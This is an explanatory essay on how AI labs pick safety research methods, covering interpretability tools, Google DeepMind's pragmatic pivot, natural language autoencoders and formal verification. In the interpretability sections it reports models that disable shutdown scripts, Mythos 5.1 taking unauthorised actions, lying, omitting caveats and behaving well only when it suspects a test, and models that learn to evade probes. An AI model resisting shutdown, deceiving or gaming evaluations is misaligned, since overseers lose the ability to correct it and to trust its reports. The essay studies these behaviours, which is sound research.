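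The comparison also makes interpretability look more prominent than it is. Labs can usually publish it without much risk, whereas a paper on defending a model against attacks may help the attackers. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so they left out research that companies shared in other forms. Evaluations often appear in system cards, and a lab that runs the same test on ten models may never write a paper about it. Paper counts are better evidence of what labs study than of how they decide whether to release a model.

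The incentives for safety by design are weak in all three columns. Delaney and colleagues expected the approach to remain rare because long-term foundational work fits poorly with companies' shorter-term priorities. They also pointed to a lack of well-researched alternatives to current ways of building AI. The cost and performance explanations both apply here, and the paper count cannot separate their effects.

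*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and reached a different conclusion about what companies neglect. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Only about 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers dealt with uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

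Strauss and colleagues argue that the study of what happens after release is neglected, and they attribute this to commercial incentives and the influence of ideas about existential risk. Much of this work would involve watching how people use models, which is neither a quick pre-release check nor an attempt to explain a model's internals. Companies may be reluctant to publish evidence that their products cause harm, however clear it is. If so, a method can be unattractive to a lab because it is likely to produce such evidence.

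They also found signs that companies were publishing less research of all kinds between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. When labs publish less, we can learn less about their work by counting their papers.

### What the conferences accept

Conference papers provide more recent data on the wider field. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers' share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

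| Subject | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people struggle to judge) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| All other subjects | 159 | 7% |

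Interpretability has been the largest subject since 2023, and over the whole period it accounted for nearly twice as many papers as red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations combined. The category is broader than deep methods, since it can include work on tools that need few resources, such as probes. Formal verification has no category of its own.

Most of these papers came from outside the labs. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of them, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Interpretability is popular among university groups, which have no launch dates to meet. We'd expect this if deadlines push labs towards quicker methods.

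But academics also judge success differently. A paper can succeed by explaining one mechanism in a small model. A lab deciding whether to release a large model needs to know whether that model is safe, and an explanation of one mechanism may not help. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits universities because researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models and can readily publish the results.

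### Evidence about unanswered attempts

None of these studies measured how often safety work ends without an answer, or whether this changes what people do next. The tractability ratings come closest, but they concern how much a whole field would progress with $10 million, and a field can advance while many of its projects fail. Some larger surveys covered other topics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. In *Prioritization of Risks* (2026), experts judged which sectors are most vulnerable and who should be responsible for reducing the risks.

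A participant in Bo and colleagues' interviews described something like the proposed mechanism. The participant recalled a colleague who was running a large study with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". Benchmarks appealed partly because they were faster and partly because they were almost certain to produce something to show. But this is a second-hand account of one academic, who was thinking about papers, not a model release.

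Delaney and colleagues made a similar argument about companies. They expected labs doing research on human feedback to favour techniques that were nearly ready to use over speculative ones, because "pay-offs will be quicker and more likely". This is almost exactly the claim about cost, but they predicted it from incentives and had not asked anyone at a lab how they chose techniques.

Published papers cannot show how often each method fails because, like system cards, they can leave out projects that ended without a result. A lab could work out its own failure rates from its records by listing, for each method, how many attempts it began in a year, how many staff-weeks they took and how many answered the intended question. To test for crowding out, it would also need to record what the staff worked on after an attempt failed.

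## Interpretability: from full understanding to quick tests of usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published an account of how it spent much of 2024 on a deep method without getting an answer. The team then changed its whole approach, and in December 2025 urged other researchers to do the same. Anthropic saw much of the same evidence and kept investing in ambitious interpretability. The two labs' choices, and the reasons they gave, help show whether labs give up deep work because failed attempts use too many resources or because the work doesn't produce useful results.

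### What full understanding would require

Some people hope to explain everything a neural network computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared this goal to an MRI scan. He wanted a checkup that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and that a lab could repeat after trying to fix the problem.

In early image-recognition models, researchers found single neurons that responded to cars or wheels. But most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it prevents them from interpreting the model one neuron at a time.

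Experiments on a model's parts can also mislead. Researchers often switch a part off to find out what it does, but other parts sometimes compensate. Several explanations may also fit the same result. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome for people who wanted to visit the tower. The edit may only have overridden the stored fact with a stronger signal for Rome, though it seemed to have replaced the fact. Mentioning the tower could even make the model answer that Barack Obama was born in Rome. The difference matters to a lab that wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons, because someone with full control of a model can fairly easily recover knowledge that the lab has only suppressed.

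Attempts at full understanding therefore tend to end with a partial explanation, which may be very weak evidence of safety. Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Suppose a deceptive model has one telltale concept, equally likely to be any of the billion, and an honest model lacks it. A search of 30 million would miss that concept 97% of the time, so finding nothing would lower an estimated 20% chance of deception to only 19.5%.

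A better map of a model's concepts could be useful long before it was complete. Wiblin summarizes Nanda's more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a search that good would miss the telltale concept 19% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 4.5%.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to untangle superposition. It takes an activation x, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, and converts it into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

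f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many entries of f at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs keep f sparse in other ways. Researchers call each entry of f a feature and hope it will correspond to one concept.

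Next, a person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature. Researchers can test the label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Each SAE usually reads only one place in a network, so covering a whole model takes many of them. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of two of its open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. Larger SAEs also need more text. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs with about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million features on 16 billion.

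A single SAE costs far less to train. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes how to train one for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single data-centre chip, by computing activations as they are needed instead of storing them. Both groups released their SAEs, so other researchers can use them without paying for training.

People's time is harder to save. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits, or chains of connected features, that its tools revealed for a prompt of only tens of words. Even then, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. If 50 words took three hours and the work grew in proportion to length, a 5,000-word transcript would take seven and a half working weeks, which is longer than any gap between Anthropic's launches from June to November 2026.

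### Six months of better scores

SAEs appealed to the Google DeepMind team because they might make any activation readable. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that it learned little about whether SAEs could do this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on the technique. The team did find that nothing broke when it applied SAEs to frontier models, and it designed new versions with lower reconstruction error. But it didn't know how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error would be good for.

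Interpretability projects usually fail more visibly, but here the team had a score that kept improving while the question behind it stayed open.

Later work showed that the score can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Making SAEs larger reduces reconstruction error slowly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two SAEs for GPT-2, an old and small model. The one with 32,000 features failed to reproduce 17.7% of the variation, and the one with 128,000 failed to reproduce 14.6%.

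Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried using SAEs to recognise harmful requests, even when these were disguised in unfamiliar ways. They chose this practical task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on it. An ordinary probe draws on the whole activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They thought a detector using only a few readable features would be less likely to do so.

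The detectors' training set had 4,046 examples, and the hardest test had 3,850. Some examples wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Others paired alarming text with a harmless instruction, such as counting its words. The hardest test used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training set.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on that test. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fit them and handled similar new ones, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activation, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

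SAEs did help the researchers notice accidental differences between their datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on that kind of problem with simpler methods. Early results can also make a new technique look better than it is. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports findings "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier.

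The test of harmful requests gave the team an answer, which the first six months had not, because the team had made a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone was enough to change course. But other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour, and in early 2025 the team made SAE research a lower priority. It still valued SAEs for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

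### The argument for trying the simplest method first

By December 2025, the team had turned this experience into general advice. The advice starts from the goal of helping artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, turn out well. The team says it would take much the same approach to other long-term, practical goals.

The team also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, for two reasons, either of which it considers sufficient. First, AGI might arrive in two to five years, and only research that is useful by then can influence it. Second, even if AGI is 20 years away, the team expects researchers who get regular feedback to make faster progress for the same effort, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

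Its next premise is that good feedback has become easier to get. Recent models cheat on tasks and recognise when they are being tested, so researchers can study those problems directly. They can also train a model to have a known hidden goal and see whether other researchers can find it.

Finally, the team argues that complete reverse-engineering is still far off and isn't needed for useful work. In one of the team's examples, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to treat a test as a test by making a simple change to the model's activations, with only a partial understanding of what was happening inside.

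Google DeepMind therefore recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. If researchers haven't found a proxy task but want to continue, the team recommends one extension with its own time limit.

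The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. While solving maths problems, the model learned that a script would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers first read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the project.

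The claim about feedback rests mainly on the team's own experience. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise said that he learned little in the first half of 2024 and much more after switching to practical tasks. But there was no comparison group, and by then the team also had more experience and better SAEs. Feedback may speed up research over any period, but this history can't establish that.

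Some good projects would have broken the two-week rule. Google DeepMind describes one, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character was, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Lindsey's team also began its work on Sonnet 4.5 out of curiosity. Google DeepMind thinks his team can work with looser limits because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

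A short time limit can still be worthwhile if it ends some good projects. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and has a 20% chance of success, so each success takes 50 weeks of work on average. Researchers then start stopping after two weeks unless they see promising signs, which appear in half of the projects that would succeed and in none of the others. Only one project in ten continues, and the average project takes 2.8 weeks. Half as many projects succeed, but each success now takes only 28 weeks of work on average. With these invented numbers, the limit reduces the time per success as long as more than about 24% of the projects that would succeed look promising by week two. It would be a bad rule for the rare breakthrough that looks unpromising at first and is worth far more than an ordinary success.

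### What the new approach might lose

The pragmatic approach could also backfire. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it. If a lab judges that work against black-box baselines, which are simple comparison methods that don't use the internals, it will keep only the projects that improve the chosen metric, even if others reveal something about how the model works. Researchers would then put in the extra effort of studying internals without being free to pursue understanding for its own sake.

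Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem by allowing proxy tasks that measure understanding. Researchers can use their explanation to predict how a small change to the prompt will alter a model's behaviour, or try to uncover a goal that others have trained into the model. When the aim is to explain a behaviour, the team doesn't consider it essential to beat other methods. Labs can therefore avoid the problem in principle, but a manager comparing projects may find an improved score easier to recognise than a better explanation.

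In the comments on the announcement, a critic objected that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs by their expected uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements. In its post, the Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team expects researchers to do too much undirected research anyway because they enjoy it.

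*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the original goal of fully understanding models. It compares testing behaviour to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and understanding a model to using a debugger that exposes many wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to help researchers see when a safety method is about to stop working.

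The essay agrees that research needs feedback but argues that ambitious work has it too. Researchers can replace a feature with their explanation of it, or remove everything outside a supposed circuit, and see whether the model still performs. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing method scores zero, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

Researchers have made some progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each had 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500 in total. The essay's author and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and often fully understand the result in a day. But they did this by training new models designed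 to be easier to interpret, so the comparison is less direct, and their methods can't yet explain a frontier model.

A sceptical commenter replied that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind, and that an answer to even one question might be wrong because of unexamined structure. The commenter still wanted ambitious projects in the field. Another argued that such projects could eventually achieve more than simple methods. If a lab trains a model to avoid triggering a probe, the model may learn to hide what the probe detects, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This is a reason to fund ambitious work for ten years even if simple methods outperform it today, but a two-week limit would tend to end such work.

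*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that the field has had few practical benefits with examples such as a better image classifier and improved language-model designs. These made models more capable, so they are weak evidence that a lab can use interpretability to determine whether a model is safe.

Amodei argued for more investment in interpretability because time was short. He expected it to reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He urged other companies to spend more on interpretability and said that export controls on chips might provide one or two extra years. By these estimates, such a method would be ready in 2030 at the earliest, so even two extra years might not be enough. Anthropic's interim target was for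 interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Nanda also thought time was short but drew the opposite conclusion. He told Wiblin he no longer saw a path to deep, reliable understanding before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI, and he favoured combining several imperfect safeguards. The disagreement is partly about whether more money would speed up ambitious work enough to matter.

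### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes how to train a language model to put activations into words. This method fits neither the hope of full understanding nor the advice to start simple. It is the activation-reading tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1.

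A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training tries to reduce the average error:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

share explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

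Initially, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers first have another Claude model summarise many snippets of text, then train the verbaliser and reconstructor to convert between activations and those summaries. This brings the share explained to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. The finished NLAs reach 0.6–0.8.

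This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The ordinary meaning of the words therefore seems to carry most of the information.

NLAs have led to discoveries that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model began writing in it. So the researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

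Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in an auditing game, in which an AI investigator looks for a hidden motive that researchers have trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Because the investigator submits a report on every attempt, most reports miss the motive even with an NLA, and outside a game nobody can look up which reports are right.

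Training and using an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. The verbaliser also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

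### Thoughts that may not be there

An NLA's descriptions can contain false claims. For a rhyme about a rabbit, an NLA generated a description that wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Such errors are common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers found that a description's general themes are more reliable than its details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

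They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original, unlike claims about the model's thoughts. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something the model under study never did and report it as found in the activation. A probe is less able to add such inferences because it only does simple arithmetic on the activation. An NLA always produces fluent text, so an inconclusive reading can look the same as a discovery.

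For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator. It searched the transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot, for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote, or to go beyond what its behaviour revealed. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them. Anthropic described ten patterns:

| What the model did | What the NLA suggested about its internal state |
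|---|---|
| Left a caveat out of its answer | It considered the caveat important |
| Complied with a request it should have refused | It thought the situation was a test of whether it would refuse |
| Took an unauthorised action | It thought the situation was a test offering that opportunity |
| Behaved well without mentioning a test | It thought it was being tested |
| Acted as if someone were checking its work | It expected a hidden grader |
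| Reasoned at length about a harmful action | It had already decided to act |
| Talked about its own inner life | It treated the answer as a rehearsed performance |
| Took a major step that the user hadn't requested | It represented the user as having approved |
| Made something up | It knew the claim was false |
| Broke a rule and described this as routine | It represented the action as wrong |

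In one example, the model spent months of simulated time talking with a user who had become very dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and encouraging contact with friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the NLA's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief passage about whether the scenario was a role-play or a test. This gives the NLA's description some support, though the verbaliser could also have inferred from the style of the conversation that it was artificial.

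The invented test of the game strategy shows more clearly what an NLA adds. Anyone reading that transcript could tell that the result was false. The NLA suggested that the model knew this, which would make the claim a lie and not just a mistake. Labs want this kind of information from white-box analysis, but the transcript can't confirm it.

Because Anthropic started with flagged transcripts, the results don't show how common these patterns are. The method would also have missed cases where a model behaved well for bad reasons and the monitoring didn't flag the transcript. An NLA used this way helps a lab interpret suspicious behaviour but provides little independent protection against problems that the monitoring misses.

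### Crowding out or learning from failure

Google DeepMind seems to have changed direction mostly because it learned from failure. The team had already trained and released its SAEs when Smith and colleagues ran their test, so trying them on another task took relatively few resources. If the resources required had been the main obstacle, the team should have wanted to use SAEs more at that point. Instead, it lost interest because a simpler method worked better on a task where it had expected SAEs to do well.

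The team does not mention launch deadlines as a reason for changing course, and it denies that it did so to prove itself useful to Google. Employees might deny this even if it were true, but researchers outside the AI companies had already argued for a similar approach.

The team introduced the two-week limit because researchers can spend many months on an idea that goes nowhere. But SAEs' performance better explains the team's decision to move away from them.

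Quick methods did displace some deeper work, since the team openly gave up on complete reverse-engineering and now tries simple methods first. In the shutdown experiment, the researchers answered the question with a simple method and never did the white-box study. That is a good use of time if the answer was right. One reason for caution is that another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after a similar clarification. Google DeepMind could not examine those models' internals to find out why.

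The team still did some work on SAEs, and it announced an updated set, Gemma Scope 2, later in December 2025. Anthropic was using NLAs in its pre-release audits before it published the method. They were expensive and sometimes wrong, but they could uncover a hidden motive that Anthropic's SAEs had failed to reveal.

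## Formal proof and trials with people

Google DeepMind's two-week limit suits projects that show early whether they are worth continuing. Formal proofs and trials with people give fewer early signs. Researchers can work on a proof for years before the last part fails, and a trial with a fixed number of participants produces its main result only at the end.

Proofs and trials are expensive for different reasons, though. Most of the expense of a proof used to be expert labour, and by 2026 AI could do much of that work. A trial still needs many people for weeks. The drop in the cost of proofs is a rare chance to test whether cost was what kept labs from using them. If it was, labs should now be starting to prove things about their models.

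### Specification, model and proof

A formal verification project needs a specification, which states what the system must do, and a model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings work. The proof shows that a system behaving as the model describes always meets the specification. Researchers usually write the proof in a formal language so that a program, called a proof checker, can verify each step.

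A wrong assumption in the model can let a bug through. *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a web page by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, gives an example from Intel. In the areas that engineers had formally verified early in the design, only one bug of its type turned up on the finished chip. The engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain other parts of the design.

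The specification for a program that sorts a list is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Deception is harder to specify, because whether an answer deceives someone depends on what that person already believes, what the model represents as true, and whether an omission matters in the circumstances. An answer that is fine for an expert may mislead a beginner, and the network's weights don't determine which answers count as deceptive. Researchers can specify narrower rules, such as never deleting a file without confirmation, but ordinary software around the model can often enforce those.

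Proof works better for a neural network that controls a machine, because engineers can say which states of the machine are good. Let x be the machine's state and F(x) its state one step later. Engineers look for a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target

V, called a Lyapunov function, works like a store of energy that keeps running down, so under standard conditions the machine must settle at the target. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes newer versions in which a second network learns the function. Finding such a function is hard, but checking one is much easier. A lab could use this approach for a chatbot only if it could say which states of a conversation are good and predict how people will respond.

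### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-known large proof about ordinary software is for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Designing, documenting, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Klein et al. (2014) put the proof that the code meets its specification at 20 person-years.

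The team wrote the main specification in about four person-months, less than 2% of the time the proof took. Language models have no equivalent specification.

According to microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a team member, the kernel cost less than $400 per line of code, or under $3.5 million in total, not counting one-off spending on tools. A comparable kernel without any proof had cost a third to half as much. A large AI lab could afford such a project, so the experts' time was probably the bigger barrier.

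### How a proof can fail late

Most of the work on seL4 went into invariants, facts that stay true whatever programs ask the kernel to do. For an invariant I, researchers have to prove two statements:

I(s₀) is true, where s₀ is the starting state

if I(s) is true, then I(s′) is true for every state s′ that one operation can reach from s

Together, these mean that the invariant always holds. Suppose a kernel has 50 operations and the team has proved the second statement for 49 of them. If an attacker can break the invariant with the fiftieth, the other 49 proofs no longer help because they all assume it holds. So the team can't guarantee that the kernel is safe, even though it has done most of the work.

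Researchers who tried to verify an operating system called UCLA Secure Unix in the 1970s got stuck well before that point. After five person-years, they had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs.

Unfinished proofs have some value because working on them exposes bugs. During the second stage of the proof of the seL4 kernel, the team found 144 defects in the code. Before that stage began in earnest, student projects and work on adapting the kernel to another type of processor had found only 16.

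Changing a system can also mean redoing finished proofs. When the seL4 team changed how programs reply to one another's messages, it altered less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again. Later, Klein et al. set out to prove that programs couldn't read information they had no right to see. The original scheduler's choice of what to run next could depend on other programs' data, so they had to modify the kernel and repair proofs they had already completed. The work took 40.7 person-months, compared with 7.4 for earlier proofs that programs couldn't gain access rights or change data without permission.

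A lab would have a harder time recovering from a failed proof about a neural network, because it can't rewrite one faulty function, as the seL4 team did with the scheduler. Further training can change weights throughout the network, so the lab might have to start the proof again.

### How Amazon's engineers adopted formal specification

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made formal methods practical by limiting what they checked. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that they had used formal specification since 2011. They described a system's design, rather than its code, in a language called TLA+. A program called a model checker then explored every sequence of events in a small version of the design. If a sequence broke the specification, the engineers could see exactly what went wrong.

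Although a model checker covers only designs of limited size, it therefore usually returns a useful answer. In this respect, it is more like a cheap check than like the seL4 proof.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* explains that the engineers already used design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and deliberately introduced faults, but still missed subtle bugs. People are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" events happen in very large systems. At a million requests a second, an event that occurs once in a billion requests happens about every 17 minutes.

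Colleagues still needed persuading, because formal methods had a reputation in industry for requiring a huge effort to verify a tiny piece of code. Marc Brooker, one of the engineers, recalls in Marc's Blog (2022) that some people doubted the effort could succeed, while others hadn't yet had enough trouble to think they needed help. The engineers presented TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and after an early success they judged that using TLA+ would probably have brought the product to market sooner than writing a proof by hand.

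AWS engineers used other techniques where they couldn't build a good enough model. For example, AWS considers a long, severe slowdown an error, but according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, the engineers knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict one. This case fits both the cost and performance explanations, since the engineers found a less expensive method that also caught bugs their other methods had missed.

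### Who pays for formal work on AI

*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from mid-2024 to late 2027.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its safety. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, then cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team, and that he expected ordinary frontier models to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway.

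ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Its initial focus is now cybersecurity, partly because, as Ammann writes, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. The reason for the change was not that failed proofs had used up ARIA's budget. But for now, the money will mostly help people use AI to verify software, rather than guarantee how the AI itself behaves.

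The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a much smaller organisation, lists five full-time researchers, including its executive director, Paul Christiano. They want to predict a neural network's behaviour by analysing its computations instead of sampling its outputs. This method would produce estimates, not strict proofs. So far, they can't do this fully even for the simplest networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

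AI companies also pay for some outside research. The Alignment Project, led by AISI, has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for many kinds of alignment research. Its first round received more than 800 applications and funded 60 grantees.

### How far AI has cut the cost of a proof

In 2026, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to help verify the whole of xv6, a small kernel that students use in lab exercises. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes their proof.

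| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort on the proof | about 20 person-years | two authors, 102 days |
| What the proof is about | the C code | the compiled program on a detailed model of the hardware |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines. Even if both worked every day, they put in 204 person-days, about a twentieth of the working days in 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because they had better tools to build on and did not prove that the kernel keeps making progress or that one process can't leak data to another. But they also covered several processor cores running at once, and hardware details that are assumptions in the seL4 proof.

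The work still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof and helped design its intermediate specifications. Their 6,058 prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

Smaller proofs can cost very little. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent converted two written proofs into a form that a computer could check, for about $140 each. Human reviewers focused on whether the agent had stated the theorems and definitions correctly.

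*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested AI on existing seL4 proofs and estimated that it would reduce human effort by 71.1% on average. But the researchers simulated human help by giving the AI the opening lines of an expert's proof, so the real reduction would be smaller if those lines were the hardest to find.

By October, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Zeldovich also worked on the project. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way.

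### Where the specification comes from

Anthropic could cover so many libraries because it already had most of the specifications. The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails. The researchers turned each test into a claim about every input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude proved it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library could satisfy most such specifications and still return wrong answers.

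The main theorem about xv6 has a similar gap. It states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few permitted errors. A system that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it produces output.

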